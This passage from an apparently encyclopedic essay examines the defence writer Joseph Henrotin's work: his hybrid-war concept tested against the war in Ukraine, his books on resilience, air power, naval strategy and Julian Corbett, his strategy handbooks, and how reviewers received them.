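The 2014 book appeared the year Russia annexed Crimea. Henrotin described the annexation as a skilful combination of separatists and Moscow's own forces, without a war in the full sense. He saw something similar in eastern Ukraine, where he noted the role of Igor Strelkov, a former officer of the Russian security services, and apparent deliveries of arms. Many people have since used "hybrid war" for disinformation, sabotage and other pressure short of war. Henrotin's definition is narrower because it requires an adversary active in a battlespace. He called the future spread of techno-guerrilla methods among states and armed groups only a hypothesis.

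Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 came much closer to what Brossollet had imagined, a state defending its own territory against armoured columns. In the first weeks, small Ukrainian teams with portable anti-tank missiles ambushed Russian columns on the roads to Kyiv, and Russia withdrew from the area after about five weeks. But Ukraine also had tanks, artillery and air defences, and the Russians had planned badly, so the missile teams do not fully explain the withdrawal. Much of the later fighting has been fairly old-fashioned regular warfare, with trenches, minefields and artillery, as well as many drones.

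Finland is the closest match among Henrotin's own cases. In the Winter War, the Finns fought almost like guerrillas in some sectors and held a conventional line in others, and he classed their war as only partly hybrid. Ukraine's war also looks partly hybrid.

The war in Ukraine supports Henrotin more strongly on sensors. Drones have made it very dangerous to move near the front, which is close to the transparent battlefield that advocates of the revolution in military affairs (RMA) promised. But Ukraine still surprised Russia when it sent troops into the Kursk region in August 2024, and neither side has been able to turn what it sees into a quick victory.

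## Air and naval strategy, the handbook and his standing in the field

Henrotin's books on other subjects also address the gap between winning battles and getting a political result. The earliest is *Au risque du chaos* ("At the risk of chaos"; Henrotin, 2004), a 288-page collection he edited on the political and strategic lessons of the Iraq war. It came out the year after the invasion, when he was in his late twenties. He repeated the title's warning in later books. Lessons from the first year of a war that lasted until 2011 were bound to be provisional, but this warning has held up well. The names of the other contributors are not established.

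### Resilience against terrorism

*La Résilience dans l'antiterrorisme* (Henrotin, 2010), subtitled *Le dernier bouclier* ("The last shield"), is a 128-page book about how a society can recover from an attack and carry on with all its activities without damage to its political, social and cultural foundations. The publisher's summary describes Henrotin as editor-in-chief of the monthly *DSI*, so he probably had that job by 2010, well before the author note of January 2017.

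The British government built its National Security Strategy of March 2008 around resilience, and France's defence white paper adopted the term the same year. Loup Francart, a retired French general, tried to sort out the word's various meanings in *What does resilience really mean* (Francart, 2010). He borrowed Henrotin's point that resilience is "virtual" in the same way as terrorism, because the strength of each lies in its supposed power, which nobody can verify until an attack has happened. Francart used this point to criticise the British strategy, which rested on predictions and so did not let anyone evaluate how resilient Britain really was.

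The point is good but slightly overstated, because governments can test part of their preparations in advance. Francart himself describes Exercise Triton, a simulated flood in 2004 in which 60 British agencies practised working together. Such an exercise can test whether the emergency services talk to each other, but not whether people will keep taking the train after a bombing, which is closer to the subject of Henrotin's book.

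### Air power and naval strategy

In his long 2005 book, *L'airpower au 21e siècle*, Henrotin examines how ideas and doctrine about air power had changed and what air forces might do next. He discusses several conflicts and the revolution in military affairs. Air power played a major part in that revolution and was one of its main beneficiaries. Air forces therefore had much to gain if governments believed in the revolution, which may have influenced what airmen wrote about it.

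Six years later he did something similar for navies. *Les fondements de la stratégie navale au XXIe siècle* (Henrotin, 2011) is a 488-page book on the foundations of naval strategy as fleets increasingly work with land, air and space forces. It covers the doctrine and prospects of all the major navies, the ships and weapons they need, the types of naval operation, and naval diplomacy.

The geographer Philippe Boulanger (2011) reviewed the book for the *Cahiers de géographie du Québec* and drew attention to Henrotin's treatment of space. Henrotin argued that in combined operations, geography helps to determine how large a force a state needs, how to structure it, and how to support it over time. He therefore discussed, with examples, the position of the forces, the weather, the shape of the theatre and the distance from bases. Boulanger thought it the most thorough synthesis since Coutau-Bégarie's.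 The book was also timely, since French and British ships were taking part in the war in Libya that year and pirates were active off Somalia. Boulanger had only mild complaints, that some points needed further development and that the book lacked precise maps. The lack of maps is a real defect, because distance and position are so important to the book's argument.

### What he takes from Julian Corbett

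Henrotin's *Julian Corbett. Renouveler la stratégie maritime* (2013) is a 146-page introduction to Corbett's life, his theories, and their influence and limits. Corbett (1854–1922) was a British lawyer, writer and journalist who became a naval historian and then a theorist. His main theoretical work, *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy*, appeared in 1911, and Coutau-Bégarie was responsible for the first French edition in 1992.

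Henrotin explained his interest in Corbett to Rémy Porte, a French army officer with a doctorate in history, in an interview published with Porte's review, *Julian Corbett, Renouveler la stratégie maritime*. He compared Corbett with Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American officer whose ideas dominated the Royal Navy in Corbett's time. Mahan concentrated on the decisive battle between fleets and considered land forces of minor use. Henrotin added that Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist of bombing, later reasoned about aircraft in much the same way. Corbett saw a navy as an instrument of state policy that mattered insofar as it controlled lines of communication and helped the army, and he thought power came from combining the services.

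Corbett was also wary of decisive battles. He emphasised the "fleet in being", which avoids a decisive fight but ties down its enemy by continuing to exist. He saw a decisive battle as one tool among several, and a dangerous one because it could "lose the war in an afternoon", in Henrotin's words, which echo Winston Churchill's remark about the British admiral John Jellicoe. The idea is close to Brossollet's "non-battle" on land, and Henrotin published his book on techno-guerrilla only a year later.

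Corbett's critics faulted him for his caution after the Battle of Jutland in 1916, when the British failed to destroy the German fleet. Some of his ideas had gone into the fleet's instructions, and officers said they lacked aggression. Henrotin thinks events proved Corbett right, because the German fleet spent the rest of the war as a fleet in being. This only partly answers the critics, because a fleet in being still ties down its opponent. The British had to keep destroyers with their battleships instead of using them against submarines.

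Henrotin also admired Corbett's readiness to change his mind. Before 1914 Corbett thought submarines were useful mainly for defending coasts, which was reasonable given how small and unstable they were. His friend Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, expected more of them. Corbett became less sceptical as the boats improved, and was fully convinced after a single German submarine, U-9, sank three British cruisers on 22 September 1914, killing some 1,400 men.

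According to Henrotin, Corbett was interested in technology only as a "supplier" of tactical changes, while his principles applied at a level above tactics. Faster ships, for example, helped an invader cross the sea and forced the defenders to adapt, but the principles for placing the defenders' forces needed only adjustment. Henrotin had made almost exactly the same argument about the United States in 2008. He may have learned it from Corbett or already believed it when he read him.

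A review on the defence website Theatrum Belli, *Renouveler la stratégie maritime*, made a related criticism. The reviewer found the book interesting and easy to read, but could not always tell Corbett's principles from Henrotin's own reflections, and suggested that readers should probably go to Corbett himself. Porte, however, praised Henrotin for explaining complex theory to non-specialists without distorting it. Both can be right, since an author can represent a theorist accurately and still leave readers unsure which ideas are whose. No reply from Henrotin is known.

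### Guerre et stratégie

Henrotin's closest link to the universities was *Guerre et stratégie: Approches, concepts* (Henrotin, Schmitt and Taillat, 2015), a 528-page handbook. He edited it for the Presses universitaires de France (PUF) with Olivier Schmitt and Stéphane Taillat, both of whom he had thanked in his 2014 book.

The French had been trying to establish research on war for about fifty years. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of the defence ministry's strategic research institute, described part of this history in *La relève stratégique* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2018). Raymond Aron gave one of the first courses, on nuclear strategy, at Sciences Po in Paris in the 1960s. Universities in Montpellier, Paris and Toulouse set up centres between 1968 and 1974. Few of these initiatives lasted or grew large enough to matter, and in 2009 Coutau-Bégarie was still complaining that the centres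 were numerous, scattered and very unproductive.

The armed forces were not always much help. In 1973 an officer named André Thieblemont told a colonel that he wanted to do a doctorate in sociology or ethnology. The colonel asked what ethnology was, then sent him to Sciences Po and had him do a master's degree in sociology instead, but Thieblemont still became an ethnologist.

In 2015, the year the handbook appeared, *Pour des War Studies en France* still described the field as marginalised and fragmented, though it credited a new generation with renewing it over the previous fifteen years or so. These conditions help explain the handbook, since students scattered among small centres needed a common introduction and there were now enough younger researchers to write one.

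Some French textbooks already existed. The Institut de stratégie comparée's bibliography on strategic theory, *Théories, concepts et méthodes*, lists Coutau-Bégarie's *Traité de stratégie*, a 2007 introduction by Vincent Desportes and Jean-François Phélizon, and *Les études stratégiques. Approches et concepts*, which Charles-Philippe David and colleagues published in 1989. The *Traité* was a very long account of one man's theory. The 1989 book came out as the Cold War was ending, so a student in 2015 could not use it to study anything that had happened since.

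The editors may have had the 1989 book in mind. In a list of his works printed in 2014, Henrotin called the forthcoming handbook *Les études stratégiques. Méthodes et concepts*, which is nearly the same title. The handbook's final title is also easy to confuse with that of another book, *Guerre et stratégie au XXIe siècle* (2014), which Christian Malis had just published.

The handbook starts from the intellectual history of strategic studies. It explains the main concepts, such as deterrence (preventing an action by threatening whoever might take it) and coercion (using threats or limited force to change an opponent's behaviour), and applies them to international security. Each chapter ends with a guide to further reading. The contributors, French and foreign, include historians, political scientists, lawyers, philosophers and sociologists. The library records do not list their names or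 say which chapters Henrotin wrote, so his part in the book beyond editing is unknown. The editors are listed alphabetically, so the order of their names does not indicate how much each contributed.

This range fits the view of the field that Schmitt set out two years later, when he was at the Center for War Studies of the University of Southern Denmark. In *Si vis pacem, intellege bellum* (Schmitt, 2017) he identified three features of war studies: a conviction that war is a fundamentally important subject, an emphasis on combining disciplines, and an effort to be politically relevant. Strategic theory as Coutau-Bégarie practised it is narrower. It looks for general principles of the art of war, and one well-read person can write it alone. Henrotin has done both kinds of work, but nearly all his other books are strategic theory.

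In its summary, PUF called the handbook the best synthesis of strategic studies available in French. PUF was promoting its own book, which had few rivals, and no independent review has come to light. The academic platform Cairn put the book online in 2020, which suggests there was still some demand for it but gives little indication of how many people used it.

### A textbook for officers

Of Henrotin's books, *Précis de stratégie militaire* (2018) most clearly grew out of his teaching. It began as an introductory manual for the war college in Yaoundé, and the ISC published an enlarged, 250-page version. In his review for *Études internationales*, André Dumoulin (2020) describes eight chapters that run from basic definitions to deterrence and arms control, with about forty boxes on historical examples and case studies.

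Two ideas hold the book together. An enemy reacts, so each side must constantly look for ways to adapt, and time matters in relation to geography. Henrotin also uses Coutau-Bégarie's division of strategy into four parts:

- the strategy of means, which covers weapons, industry and logistics
- declaratory strategy, or what a state announces about its intentions
- operational strategy
- organic strategy, which covers how a state organises its forces.

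The handbook presents Brossollet's anti-tank scheme as an alternative strategy for a nuclear power and covers Boyd's ideas on manoeuvre. Its examples come from China, Africa and Colombia as well as the West, which was probably useful in Cameroon. Dumoulin called the book an excellent introduction and wrote that Coutau-Bégarie would have been delighted. He also enjoyed Henrotin's "impertinence", which he considered a necessary corrective to general news media that know little about doctrine.

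### Reviews and citations

Boulanger's review is the best independent evidence of Henrotin's academic standing, because Boulanger worked in another discipline, wrote for a Canadian journal, and has no known connection with Henrotin. Dumoulin's praise in 2020 deserves the same caution as his earlier review, because of his link to CAPRI. Porte and Theatrum Belli show that military readers took the Corbett book seriously.

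Francart's citation means more than a polite review because he used Henrotin's idea in his own argument. Tisseron did something similar with the article on robots. Two citations are a small sample, and both come from people who write for the armed forces.

The ISC's reading lists are not independent evidence of Henrotin's standing, because he was a researcher there. Its list on technology and war, *Sociologie des techniques*, includes two of his works. The ISC published one of them, *La stratégie génétique dans la stratégie des moyens*, in 2004, so his connection with the institute goes back twelve years further than the first dated mention of his post.

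No known prize, parliamentary hearing, doctoral thesis or official report shows a wider influence. The known reviews stop in 2020, so they can't show how readers have received his ideas since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, or how much the press has relied on him to explain it. On this evidence, French-speaking readers with a professional interest in defence respect Henrotin for his syntheses, but his influence on academic research is unproven.

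### Between the magazine, the staff college and the university

Henrotin works in three settings with different demands. A magazine article must be clear, run to a few pages and appear while the subject is current. Officers on a course want concepts they can use, and some know more about combat than their lecturer. University researchers want to see the method and sources, and give most credit to work that other specialists have checked. Someone who moves between these settings can use an officer's experience in a textbook or a theorist's distinction in an article about drones, but may miss the credit that a university career would give for fewer, more specialised publications.

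Henrotin works in a small circle, so the people best placed to judge his work have often been his publishers, contributors or colleagues. Olivier Zajec, the *DSI* contributor who later ran the institute in Lyon, also directed Argos, which published the Corbett book. There is nothing improper in these ties.

Henrotin considered the position of civilians among soldiers in his writing on Corbett, whom he called one of the first civilian strategists to work with the military. Corbett had never served at sea, and naval officers could be a closed group. They listened to him largely because Fisher was his friend. The Theatrum Belli reviewer drew the same lesson but worried that armies might leave new ideas to civilians and stop expecting them from their own officers. Henrotin has taught officers in at least three countries, but there is no record of a commander acting on his advice as Fisher did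 on Corbett's.
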